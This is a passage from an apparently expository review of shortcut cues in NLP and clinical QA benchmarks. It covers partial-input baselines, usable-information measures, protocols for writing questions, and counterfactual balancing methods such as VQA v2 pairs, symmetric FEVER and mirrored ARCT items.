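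That cue would have been hard to find by reading. Deleting conspicuous phrases that recurred in the faulty steps, such as "repetitive loop", left the classifier's accuracy at 98.4%. The classifier gave the most weight to ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now".

### What a high score leaves open

A model given the whole item may use all of it even when a partial-input baseline scores well. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They used RoBERTa, which scored 70% on SNLI when trained on hypotheses alone and 91% when trained on full items.

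In one test for shortcuts, researchers picked items that simple models had labelled correctly, mostly from the hypothesis, and rewrote each premise by hand so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. For example, one premise put a girl and an ox in a green field, which contradicted the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is entailed. A model that relied on cues in the hypothesis would still give the original label, which is now wrong.

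RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items right without retraining, while a word-based model that also saw both sentences got 16%. Srikanth and Rudinger did the same with 300 items from a related task, in which a model decides whether an added sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa scored about 75% on these, where guessing would give 50%.

The result is less reassuring than the paper's title. Accuracy was between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of label change in SNLI, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Overall accuracy on the edited items was also well below the 91% on ordinary items. Debatable labels may account for some of that gap, because the two researchers did not always agree on the edited items (kappa = 0.78).

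Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", enough to suspect that a model ignores the context but not to prove it. Balepur and colleagues take a similar view of choices-only scores, though others dispute it.

Rewriting premises by hand limits such a test to a few hundred items. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the rewriting by replacing each premise with one from another, randomly chosen item. The hypothesis is then unrelated to the premise, so the right label is almost always neutral. They counted how often a model's answer changed after the swap on items it had originally labelled entailment or contradiction.

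They ran this test on ten datasets from four tasks, including reading comprehension and questions about images. How much models relied on one part of the item depended mainly on the dataset, so the SNLI result may not hold for other data. The swap is also easy to detect, because a random premise is usually about a different subject. A model could notice the mismatch yet still rely on cues whenever the premise is relevant.

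### Usable information

Accuracy records whether a prediction was right but not how far the input helped. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure this help in bits, for a chosen type of model such as BERT. They train the model once with the input and once with an empty string, so that the second version learns only how common each label is. For an item with input x and correct label y, the usable information is

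PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y),

where g′[x](y) is the probability that the model with the input gives to the correct label, and g[∅](y) is the probability from the model without it. PVI stands for pointwise V-information, and V is the type of model.

Suppose the model without input gives each of three labels a probability of one third, and the model given the hypothesis gives the correct label a probability of 0.8. The PVI is log₂(0.8 / 0.333), or 1.26 bits, out of a possible 1.58. If the second model gave the correct label a probability of only 0.1, the PVI would be −1.74 bits, because the hypothesis would have lowered that label's probability.

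The average over all items shows how much a part of the input tells the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues report these averages for BERT on SNLI, in bits:

| What BERT sees | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Both sentences, words shuffled | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Words that the two sentences share | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
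| Premise only | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The hypothesis alone provides nearly half of the information that BERT gets from the full item, and the premise alone provides none. Together they provide about 0.6 bits more than the hypothesis alone, so the premise is useful to BERT when paired with the hypothesis. Word order adds very little. Shared words are most useful to BERT for identifying entailment, as the overlap rule predicts.

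Usable information accounts for how common each label is, so researchers can use it to compare datasets with different majority-class baselines. It also gives each item its own value. Items with very low values are worth checking by hand, because Ethayarajh and colleagues found wrong labels among the lowest-scoring items in SNLI and in a grammar dataset. *Data Checklist* (2024) builds on the same measure to give dataset authors a set of routine tests, similar to software unit tests.

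The measure doesn't remove the limits of partial-input tests. Its value depends on the type of model, and a high value for the full item may come from reasoning or from a cue that appears only when both sentences are read together. With the code words of Feng and colleagues, BERT could reach almost the full 1.58 bits without reasoning about what the sentences mean.

### Language models that never trained on the dataset

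The classifiers in these audits are trained on a dataset's labels, so the results may not apply to a general model that only receives a prompt. Recent results suggest that an audit is a good guide to what a model can learn from the dataset, but is much less reliable for predicting the behavior of a model that hasn't been trained on it.

The clearest evidence comes from Xu and Gao's experiment on the ALFAgent logs. In 310 of the 311 logs, the agent's written reasoning stops at the faulty step because of how the benchmark's makers inserted the error. Xu and Gao filled the later steps with plausible reasoning, which removed this cue but left the error in place. They then compared models trained on the benchmark's labels with models that had only a prompt.

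| Model | Accuracy on the original logs | Points lost after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained (two runs) | 99.7–100% | 97.7 and 99.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained (two runs) | 99.7–100% | 35.7 and 30.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 57.2% | 9.0 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 58.8% | 4.2 |

Before training, Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 points. A word-based classifier that had no information about where the reasoning stopped lost only 9 points, so most of the trained models' losses came from the missing cue rather than from confusion caused by the added text. On the original logs, the trained models would have led the ranking by about 41 points.

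Brown and colleagues found a similar divide in visual benchmarks. Before training on either benchmark, Qwen2-7B scored about 25% without images or videos on both VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and MMStar, whose makers selected questions that need the image. Training on the other folds of each benchmark added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar. With prompting alone, the two benchmarks would have looked equally sound.

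A model can also learn such patterns without access to the test set. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that takes video, on 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 points without them.

Solved examples in a prompt may have a milder version of this effect. When Elazar and colleagues gave GPT-3 more examples, its accuracy rose, but it changed its answer less often when they swapped the premise.

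For inference, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis directly tested whether a hypothesis-only classifier still predicts how untrained models behave. They damaged the text of MultiNLI's easy items, which the classifier had got right, and of its hard ones. If a model uses the same cues as the classifier, its accuracy should fall less on the easy items. OLMo 3 32B's accuracy fell 18.1 points less on the easy items when the premise was missing and 10.2 points less when the words were in random order. A smaller OLMo model and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern.

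Among the commercially hosted models, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy items when the nouns were deleted, while Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference under any change. On newly written items in MultiNLI's style, all three models lost less on the easy ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis can't explain the contrast. The models may have memorised parts of MultiNLI, or they may use cues that a simple word-based classifier misses, such as word overlap.

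Memorisation probably doesn't explain the results for the models with downloadable weights. In 80 comparisons, items whose premises appeared in a public training collection for OLMo held up no better, on average, than the others. That check covers only exact copies of the text, and it isn't possible for models whose training data is secret.

Tests with damaged text also need to correct for a prompted model's bias towards one label, which lowers accuracy even if the model can still tell the items apart. With the nouns deleted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MultiNLI items and seemed to keep only 22% of its above-chance accuracy. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each label's average score across all items before picking the highest-scoring label, the figure rose to 49%.

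## Rules for writing questions without cues

Many cues come from the writing task, so researchers have tried changing what writers see, what they are told and who checks their work. Several of these changes weakened the cue they targeted. Most also had a drawback, such as less agreement about the labels or a stronger cue elsewhere in the item.

### Editing or pairing sentences instead of writing them

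Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, had 19 professional annotators write inference items in five ways. The ordinary task, taken from MultiNLI, gives the writer an empty box for each label. The other four tasks change what the writer sees:

- **Paragraph:** the premise is a whole paragraph, which gives the writer more to draw inferences from.
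- **Edit the premise:** each box already contains the premise, and the writer changes it to fit the label.
- **Edit a similar sentence:** each box contains a related sentence from elsewhere in Wikipedia.
- **Contrast:** the writer sees a second, similar premise and writes one sentence that is true only of the first and one that is false only of the first. This task produces no neutral items.

Editing should weaken the cues in the hypothesis because all three hypotheses start from the same text. One writer made a contradiction by changing "promote" to "demote" in a sentence about Deaf people's rights. This edit is as easy as adding "never", but it doesn't leave a word that recurs in other contradictions.

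The table shows how RoBERTa did on three of the new tasks and the ordinary one. For the last column, the researchers trained RoBERTa on each set of 8,500 items and then on eight other language tasks. Without first training on any inference data, it averaged 67.3 on those eight tasks.

| Writing task | Hypothesis only | Both sentences | Average on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.9% | 84.8% | 72.2 |
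| Paragraph | 48.3% | 78.3% | 70.3 |
| Edit the premise | 40.4% | 82.9% | 69.6 |
| Edit a similar sentence | 45.1% | 82.5% | 70.3 |

Guessing would score about 33%, so editing the premise removed most of what the classifier could use. In the ordinary data, 231 of the 255 hypotheses with "never" were contradictions. In the edited-premise data, the word most closely tied to a label was "years", and only 135 of the 239 hypotheses with it were neutral. The contrast task has two labels, and its hypothesis-only score was 56.9%, compared with 62.4% for a same-sized two-label sample of MultiNLI.

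The scoring sets had only about 300 items, so each score could be off by 5 or 6 points, but chance can't explain a drop of more than 17. Practice may explain some of the drop, since many annotators worked on several tasks in turn and the researchers gave them feedback throughout, including warnings against systematic patterns. Annotators also kept some of their old habits. A classifier trained on hypotheses from the task of editing a similar sentence scored 50.7% on MultiNLI's hypotheses, almost as high as one trained on the ordinary data (52.2%).

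All four new tasks produced worse training data than the ordinary one, and a second model, XLNet, gave the same result. Training quality matters less for a benchmark, and Bowman and colleagues suggest that the new tasks may be useful for collecting test data. Nobody checked the labels a second time, so it's unclear whether editing leads to more labelling errors. Editing didn't save time, as each prompt took three to four minutes under every method.

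Another option is to pair sentences automatically instead of having people write hypotheses. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) used software to pair each sentence with a similar one from news articles or Wikipedia. They made another set by matching English Wikipedia sentences with related sentences machine-translated from five other languages. Crowd workers then labelled the pairs. The same budget paid for about twice as many items this way as when workers wrote the hypotheses.

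| Dataset | Hypothesis only | Most common label | Overlap in entailments | Overlap in contradictions | Labels matching the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, news | 47.8% | 38.1% | 23.5% | 18.4% | 78.7% |
| Written, Wikipedia | 32.1% | 35.5% | 31.2% | 23.4% | 76.4% |
| Paired, news | 38.8% | 44.3% | 46.6% | 21.8% | 72.9% |
| Paired, Wikipedia | 44.6% | 45.0% | 52.7% | 31.7% | 74.1% |
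| Translated, Wikipedia | 32.4% | 40.5% | 41.3% | 20.0% | 72.8% |

The hypothesis-only classifier found no useful cues in the paired and translated data, but it found none in the written Wikipedia items either. With only a few thousand training items, the test was probably too weak to show that pairing removed cues. Pairing did strengthen the word-overlap cue. Among pairs of news sentences, the proportion of shared words was more than twice as high in entailed pairs as in contradictory ones.

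Workers also agreed less about the labels, perhaps partly because two sentences from different articles often have different subjects. In one pair labelled a contradiction, both sentences begin "Its flowers are" and give different colours, but they conflict only if they describe the same plant. Training RoBERTa on paired or translated items before five other tasks lowered its average score on those tasks by 4 to 5 points, while training it on written items changed the average by half a point or less. BERT, an older model, gained slightly from every dataset. Vania and colleagues concluded that people should keep writing the hypotheses and that researchers should improve the writing process.

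### Training and supervising writers

The simplest improvement is to tell writers which cues to avoid. The OCNLI team encouraged writers of its Chinese inference dataset to avoid negation in contradictions, which made the data harder for models. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) updated the rules as the writing went on. About 100 crowd workers, divided into three groups, wrote inference items for five weeks. One group had no expert help. For the other two, linguists analysed each week's items and set new rules for the next week. One of these two groups could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

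Each week the linguists banned five to seven more words for each label, choosing words with high pointwise mutual information (PMI) with that label. They also offered writers a small bonus for optional challenges, such as writing a hypothesis that shares no content words with the premise, or one that uses only the premise's content words. Another challenge was to use a word banned for one label in a hypothesis with a different label. Writers attempted a challenge in 29% of items without the chatroom and 21% with it.

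The average PMI between words and labels fell in both supervised groups and rose in the unsupervised one. The hypothesis-only score rose in all three groups as the classifier got more training data, but less in the supervised groups. That difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the scores stayed above chance. Word overlap alone beat the majority-class baseline by 9.5 points in the unsupervised group and by 8.1 and 6.9 points in the supervised ones.

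A RoBERTa model trained only on MultiNLI did worse on the supervised items. By the last week, it got 87% of the unsupervised group's items right, compared with 82% for the supervised group without a chatroom and 84% for the supervised group with one. But its accuracy on items from the group without a chatroom was already 2 points lower than on the unsupervised items in the first week, before any rules applied, so the rules probably account for only about 3 points of the final 5-point gap.

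Agreement between workers was lower in the supervised groups (a kappa of about 0.64, compared with 0.71). Parrish and colleagues think harder items are the likely cause. Including the linguists' time, an item cost about 38 cents without supervision, 50 cents with it and 60 cents with the chatroom, which had no measurable benefit. Training on the supervised items did not improve models' scores on other inference datasets.

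Multiple-choice questions give writers more ways to reveal the answer. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, randomly assigned crowd workers to four methods of writing questions about a passage, each with four options. All writers were told to avoid reusing the passage's words in the options and to make the wrong options tempting. One group got no further help, and another also had to explain what made each question difficult. The other two groups took a tutorial and then wrote three small batches of questions. After each batch, they got feedback and only the best writers continued. Experts graded one of these groups, and fellow workers took over most of the grading for the other.

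The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on about 1,500 questions per method. Guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Full item | Passage and options | Question and options | Options only | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 88.8% | 69.9% | 41.9% | 34.9% | $1.75 |
| Written explanations | 86.5% | 57.9% | 38.3% | 33.9% | $2.00 |
| Graded by workers | 81.8% | 57.7% | 43.9% | 35.2% | $5.00 |
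| Graded by experts | 81.3% | 52.0% | 42.8% | 35.7% | $3.76 |

Expert grading lowered a model's score without the question by 18 points. Writers who had only instructions often copied one- or two-word answers from the passage, so a model could probably look for the option that the passage supported. The expert-graded writers used longer options, which tended to rephrase the passage. The score fell even though 15% of their questions were generic, compared with 3% in the instructions-only group. A model loses little when a generic question, such as "Which of the following is true?", is missing.

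The experts don't account for all of the drop, however. The score fell by 12 points among writers who only had to explain their questions, even though about half of the sampled explanations were duplicates or near-duplicates. The experiment can't separate the effects of teaching from those of selection, because only a fifth of the workers who finished the tutorial reached the final round.

No method reduced the cues in the options. Right answers were longer than wrong ones in all four datasets, and a rule based only on length scored 32% to 34%, about as well as RoBERTa did when given only the options. Graders judged whether a question was clear, creative and hard to answer by skimming, and whether the wrong options were distracting. Their form didn't ask about length, so a writer could get a high grade even if the right answer was always the longest.

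### Asking the question without seeing the answer

Someone who writes a question while looking at the answer tends to reuse its words. In SQuAD, this lets a model find the answer by matching words. Hiding the answer from the person asking is one way to prevent this. Nangia and colleagues describe how, for the dialogue dataset QuAC, one worker had a Wikipedia article and another asked questions about it without seeing it. Google's Natural Questions uses queries that people typed into a search engine, so the people asking generally didn't know the answer.

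Raghavan, Patwardhan and colleagues at IBM applied the idea to hospital records in *Annotating Electronic Medical Records for Question Answering* (2018). They worried that a medical student who read "the most recent colonoscopy was done in 2005" would ask when the most recent colonoscopy was done. A model trained on such questions would learn to match wording and might then fail on the questions physicians ask.

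The researchers therefore showed the 11 students only part of the record before they asked their questions. The students saw either a summary screen, with lists of problems, drugs and test results, or one recent note, and imagined that they were about to see the patient. They could ask about anything the record might contain, whether or not it did. The researchers also added standard questions for every patient, such as "When was the last mammogram?"

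In the first of five pilots, the person who wrote a question could also answer it, and the researchers noticed that this biased the answers. From the second pilot on, a different student answered. Agreement between two students answering the same questions rose from a kappa of 0.36 to 0.54, but the researchers had also clarified what counted as an answer, so separating the roles may account for only part of the rise. Agreement reached 0.71 in the fourth pilot, when students began going through every note in order.

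These figures measure how consistently people found answers. Raghavan and colleagues didn't test whether a model could find the answers by matching words. Some word overlap is likely, because 914 of the 2,492 questions in a sample came from reading a recent note.

The emrQA project later made templates from the students' questions and filled them with terms from the patient's notes. This put the words of the answer back into the questions and undid much of the protection.

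### Clinical questions written by language models

In two clinical benchmarks from 2026, a language model writes the questions and medical experts check them. The model has the relevant notes when it writes, so the designers can't rely on the question writer being unaware of the answer. Instead, they set rules for the content of the questions.

For *EHRNote-ChatQA*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write series of related five-option questions about the discharge summaries of 967 patients. The prompt banned questions that medical knowledge alone could answer. It also required some wrong options to mention the same drugs or conditions as the right one, so that a model being tested couldn't just pick the option whose terms appear in the notes.

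Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, this time to write questions a doctor might have when admitting a patient. Their benchmark, BRIE, takes free-text answers. They gave the model the admission note, to show what mattered at the time, and a list of facts from earlier notes. Every answer had to come from the earlier facts alone, so that the questions would test searching the old record rather than reading a summary of it.

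The table below shows invented questions that break these rules, along with versions that follow them. The second row covers a related problem, in which one question assumes the answer to another.

| Problem | Flawed question | Corrected question |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge is enough | Why do patients with atrial fibrillation take warfarin? | Why did this patient's doctors stop warfarin? |
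| It reveals the answer to "What symptom led to the admission?" | What did the tests for the patient's chest pain show? | What did the tests for that symptom show? |
| The admission note already gives the latest heart scan result | What did the latest heart scan show? | How have the heart scan results changed since the first one? |

The correction in the second row works as long as the questions stay together. Kim and colleagues use the same solution in a sample series, where the first question is what symptoms led to the admission and the second is what the evaluation of "those symptoms" revealed. The corrected question about warfarin could also fail in a different set, because it would give away the answer to "Is the patient still taking warfarin?" Whoever assembles a set therefore has to check the questions against each other as well as individually.

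Neither paper's main results measure whether the rules reduced cues. Kim and colleagues focus on how well models answer and cite evidence, and on how errors carry over from one question to the next. A direct test would give a model the questions and options without the notes. This would be worth doing because the 12 medical experts reviewed the items for accuracy and realism and could easily have missed cues in the wording.

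Their questions about evidence may have a cue of this kind. After each clinical question, the model has to pick the sections of the notes that support its answer. A wrong option may list only some of the right sections, mix some of them with irrelevant ones, or list all of them plus extras. The right option would then share sections with most of the others, so a model could find it by choosing the most typical option.

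The natural test for BRIE is to withhold the earlier notes and see how much of the answer a model can still give. Cahoon and colleagues do report a result that bears on word matching. They compared giving a model the patient's most recent notes with giving it notes chosen by a search program. For three smaller models, searching for the question's words changed the share of expected facts found by +7, −3 and −7 points, while searching by meaning raised it by 18, 6 and 3 points. Shared words alone were evidently a poor guide to the evidence, unlike in emrQA.

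Two physicians reviewed each of the 675 generated questions against 14 criteria covering the question, its answer and the supporting facts. They considered 84% of the questions clinically relevant but only 73% realistically phrased. The researchers kept 508 questions.

### Rules from educational testing

Teachers and exam boards have long had rules against giving answers away, and Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez reviewed these guidelines in 2002. For *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues used a list of 19 rules from a 2006 study of nursing exams. About half of the rules are meant to keep questions clear. Others target cues, as in these examples from existing benchmarks:

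| Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Options have similar length and detail | "a violent disturbance of the atmosphere with high winds" beside "ideas in print media" |
| Options fit the question's grammar | "The moon orbits an object that orbits the", with the option "mars" |
| The right option doesn't repeat the question's words | A question about returning to work, with the answer "leave work" |
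| The right option doesn't combine parts of the others | "a plethora of snow", where another option is "absolutely zero snow outside" |
| Options don't give logical cues | "Who has blood and parents?", where the only "who" among the options is "person" |
| Wrong options are plausible | 1.5 as a probability |
| Options avoid absolute terms | "nothing will happen" |

Language models checked up to 1,000 items from each of twelve benchmarks against the rules. The average HellaSwag item broke 44% of the rules, and every one broke at least two, a level the nursing study had treated as unacceptable. In seven of the benchmarks, more than 90% of items apparently broke two or more. Benchmarks taken from student exams did much better than those written by crowd workers or software.

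These counts are rough. The best single model's labels matched human judgements of rule violations 82% of the time, but always answering "no violation" would have matched them 74% of the time. Balepur and colleagues improved the match somewhat by choosing the best model for each rule.

Most of the violations probably didn't help models. Averaged across the benchmarks, ten models correctly answered 75% of the items with two or more violations and 84% of the rest. If the violations had mainly given answers away, the models should have scored higher on the items with more of them. The most common violations were unclear wording, questions that didn't state the problem directly, mismatched grammar and implausible wrong options. The first two make an item harder.

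Removing the items with two or more violations also changed the models' ranking slightly more than removing the same number at random. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had also judged the items on seven of the 19 rules. If it tended to flag items that it would answer wrongly, removing them would have favoured it.

The audit also found that repairing one fault in a benchmark can make another more common. In GoldenSwag, the corrected subset of HellaSwag, the share of items with several right answers fell from 18% to 4%, and the share with options of unequal length fell from 52% to 43%, but the share with mismatched grammar rose from 68% to 79%. In MMLU-Pro, which used a language model to add wrong options to MMLU questions, the share of items with implausible options rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than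 one right answer rose from 10% to 22%. For example, the answer to one MMLU-Pro question about how much an atomic number changes is "zero", but one of the added "wrong" options is "does not change".

Asking a model to fix the violations worked only partly. Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen 235B items from TruthfulQA, along with a list of each item's violations. The share of items with two or more violations fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, and only 26% to 32% had none. More than half of the rewrites contained a new violation.

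The rules also miss some important cues. The strongest surface cue in TruthfulQA is the habit of starting true answers with "no". None of the 19 rules would catch it, because it is visible only when someone compares many items. Even if writers follow the rules for every item, the dataset still needs a partial-input baseline.

### Two questions rewritten

Suppose a discharge summary says: "Metformin stopped because of declining kidney function. Started insulin glargine." The summary lists no other diabetes drugs. A writer looking at it might ask:

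*Was metformin stopped because of declining kidney function?* (Yes)

The question copies the note almost word for word, so a model can answer by matching. It also reveals that the patient was taking metformin. And because poor kidney function is a common reason to stop this drug, anyone with medical training could guess the answer without the note. A better question is one that a clinician who knew only about the diabetes might ask:

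*Did the patient go home on any diabetes tablets?* (No)

To answer the question, a model has to find both changes and know that metformin comes as a tablet and insulin glargine as an injection. A guess from general knowledge would probably be "yes", since many people with diabetes take tablets. The dataset also needs patients for whom the answer to the same question is "yes"; otherwise the word "tablets" could become a cue.

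The second item is multiple choice:

*A woman's calf swells five days after hip surgery. What should her doctor do first?*

- A. Nothing
- B. Order an ultrasound scan, which usually finds a clot and uses no radiation
- C. Always begin with an X-ray
- D. Blood sugar

Option B is right, and its length, hedge and reasons all point to it. Option A is implausible, C contains "always", and D doesn't fit the grammar of the question. Here is a version with more even options:

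*A woman's calf swells five days after hip surgery. Which test should come first?*

- A. Plain X-ray
- B. Ultrasound scan
- C. D-dimer test
- D. Contrast venogram

The options now have the same form and nearly the same length, and all are tests. A model could still guess from them that the question is about a blood clot in the leg, but that wouldn't be enough to choose the right one. The D-dimer test measures a substance in the blood that also rises after surgery, so it is of little use for this patient. It would usually be the right first test for someone with mild calf pain and a low risk of a clot. A model therefore has to read about the patient to choose between B and C.

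## Balancing positive and negative items

Balancing "yes" and "no" answers stops a model from scoring well by always giving the same answer, but it doesn't remove cues in the wording. Suppose a benchmark has 200 yes/no questions about patient records, and the answer to half of them is "yes". The phrase "any history of" could still appear in 60 questions, 48 of which have the answer "no".

| Question | Answer is yes | Answer is no | Right if the phrase means "no" |
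|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "any history of" | 12 | 48 | 48 |
| Does not contain it | 88 | 52 | 88 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 136 |

A model that answers "no" when the phrase appears and "yes" otherwise gets 136 of 200 items right (68%) without opening a record. The benchmark has label balance, meaning equal numbers of items for each label, but lacks cue balance, in which each cue appears equally often with each label.

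Deleting 36 of the "no" questions that contain the phrase would fix only one cue and leave more "yes" answers than "no" answers. A more thorough repair is to ask every question about two records, one for which the answer is "yes" and one for which it is "no". The phrase then occurs in 120 of 400 items, 60 with each answer, and the rule gets 200 right, or 50%. Every other word in the questions is also split evenly between the two answers, including cues that nobody has noticed, so the z-statistic for each word is zero.

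Pairing doesn't balance the records themselves. If patients with long records more often have the condition in question, a model can still use record length to predict the answer. Finding a second record that suits the question can also be hard.

### Pairs of pictures

Visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture, was an early use of this method. People wrote the questions for VQA, a large dataset, while looking at the pictures, so they asked whether there was a clock tower only when they could see one. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that the answer was "yes" for 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing". Balancing the overall numbers of "yes" and "no" answers would leave both patterns in place.

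In *Yin and Yang*, Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) balanced the part of VQA that uses clipart scenes. Given a scene and a yes/no question, crowd workers changed the scene as little as possible to reverse the answer. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. Workers couldn't make such a change for about 6% of the test scenes, for example because the clipart library had no rain. In another 15% of the balanced test set, the most common answer from ten other workers differed from the intended one.

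| Model | Training data | Original test | Balanced test | Both scenes of a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Original | 78.9 | 66.0 | 0% |
| Question only | Balanced | 60.8 | 63.3 | 0% |
| Question and scene | Original | 79.2 | 68.1 | 9.8% |
| Question and scene | Balanced | 72.8 | 74.7 | 34.7% |

The scores in the two middle columns include partial credit for questions on which the ten workers disagreed, so always answering "no" scores 63.9 on the balanced test rather than 50. On the original test, a model given the scene scored only 0.3 points higher than one without it.

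The last column is the most informative because a model that ignores the scene gives the same answer to both halves of a pair, so it always gets one wrong. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. The model trained on the original data did worse because it usually gave both scenes the same answer. Even after balanced training, the model scored only about 10 points above guessing.

Photographs are harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues had workers look for a second one instead. Software found the 24 photographs most similar to the original, and the worker picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions. One such question was "What color is the banana?", which required a photograph of a banana that wasn't yellow. For about 9% of questions, the new photograph had the same answer as the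 original. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million question-photograph pairs.

| Model | Original training and test | Original training, balanced test | Balanced training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2 | 41.4 | 43.0 |
| MCB, winner of a 2016 competition | 60.4 | 54.2 | 59.1 |

The balanced training set was also about twice as large as the original. With a balanced set of the original size, MCB scored 56.1, so about 3 of the 5 points it regained came from the extra data. MCB's initial drop was largest on yes/no questions, from 81.2 to 70.4.

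Balancing weakened the cues in the questions without eliminating them. On the yes/no questions in the official VQA v2 test, a question-only model scored 67.0, compared with 61.2 for always giving the most common answer. Incomplete pairing probably explains much of this difference. *AdaVQA* (2021) still describes many models as influenced by the wording of the question. It also describes VQA-CP, another approach, which splits the data so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. A model that learned to answer "tennis" to every question about sport then does badly, though the test questions can still contain cues.

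### Balancing both the claim and the evidence

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) balanced both parts of the input in FEVER, whereas pairing questions with new pictures balances only the questions. FEVER is a dataset in which a model decides whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Some of FEVER's writers made false claims by altering true ones, often using a negation. In the training set, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" and 87% of the occurrences of "refused to" were in refuted claims. A version of BERT given only the claims classified 61.7% correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

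Some of that score could come from knowing the facts. To check, the researchers trained an older model on claims alone. It scored 57.3% with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones, so prior knowledge of words added little.

For their test set, they took a claim and its evidence and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that reversed the facts. Combining the two claims with the two pieces of evidence gives four items:

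| | Evidence: Tim Roth is an English actor and director | Evidence: Tim Roth is an American actor and director |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor | Supports | Refutes |
| Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor | Refutes | Supports |

Each claim and each piece of evidence appears once with each label, so neither predicts the label by itself. Some of the evidence is now false, so a model also can't rely on facts about Tim Roth from its training. The symmetric test set has 956 items, made from 239 original pairs. Two people checked 285 of the items and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time.

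NSMN, then the leading system, got 81.8% of FEVER's ordinary supported and refuted claims right but only 58.7% of the newly created items, where guessing would get about half right. The researchers had started from pairs that NSMN got right, which might have made the new items unusually hard for that system. But the accuracy of BERT, which was not used to select the pairs, fell even further, from 86.2% to 58.3%.

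Writing a large symmetric training set would have been too expensive, so Schuster and colleagues tried to balance the existing one by giving more weight to claims in which a giveaway phrase appears with an unusual label, such as a supported claim containing "did not". After weighting, "did not" appeared with the refuted label only 35% of the time, close to the one third expected by chance. BERT's accuracy rose by only 3.3 points on the new items and fell by 1.6 points on ordinary claims. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists 66% as the best result from a later training method, compared with 55% to 56% for plain BERT.

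A symmetric set can still contain cues that depend on both sentences, such as the number of words they share. Its successor, VitaminC, uses pairs of similarly worded evidence texts, one supporting a claim and the other contradicting it, according to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020). In the 2026 audit by Namjoo and colleagues, six surface features were less informative about VitaminC's labels than about FEVER's.

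### Mirrored arguments

One benchmark's design made it possible to reverse nearly every item by negating a single sentence. In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model gets a claim and a reason and must choose which of two assumptions, called warrants, links them. The wrong warrant would support the opposite claim. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, therefore negated each claim, which made the wrong warrant the right one, as in this paraphrased item:

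| | Original item | Mirrored item |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google's monopoly does no harm | Google's monopoly does harm |
| Reason | Nobody is forced to use Google | Nobody is forced to use Google |
| Right warrant | Rival search sites do not send users to Google | Rival search sites all send users to Google |
| Wrong warrant | Rival search sites all send users to Google | Rival search sites do not send users to Google |

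BERT's best run scored 77% on the original test, only three points below people without training in the task. But the word "not" was a cue. In 64% of items it appeared in just one of the warrants, and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. On a test set containing both the original items and their mirror images, BERT's best run scored 53% and its average was 50%.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT learned nothing about understanding arguments and that cues explain its whole score. They argue partly from the finding that BERT scored up to 71% from the warrants alone, and that adding the reason gave up to four more points and adding the claim gave two. Adding up these figures provides only weak evidence, because the gains are differences between the best of 20 runs. The typical run did worse with warrants and reasons than with warrants alone. The mirrored test is much stronger evidence, because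 a model that used the claim to choose a warrant should have done better than chance.

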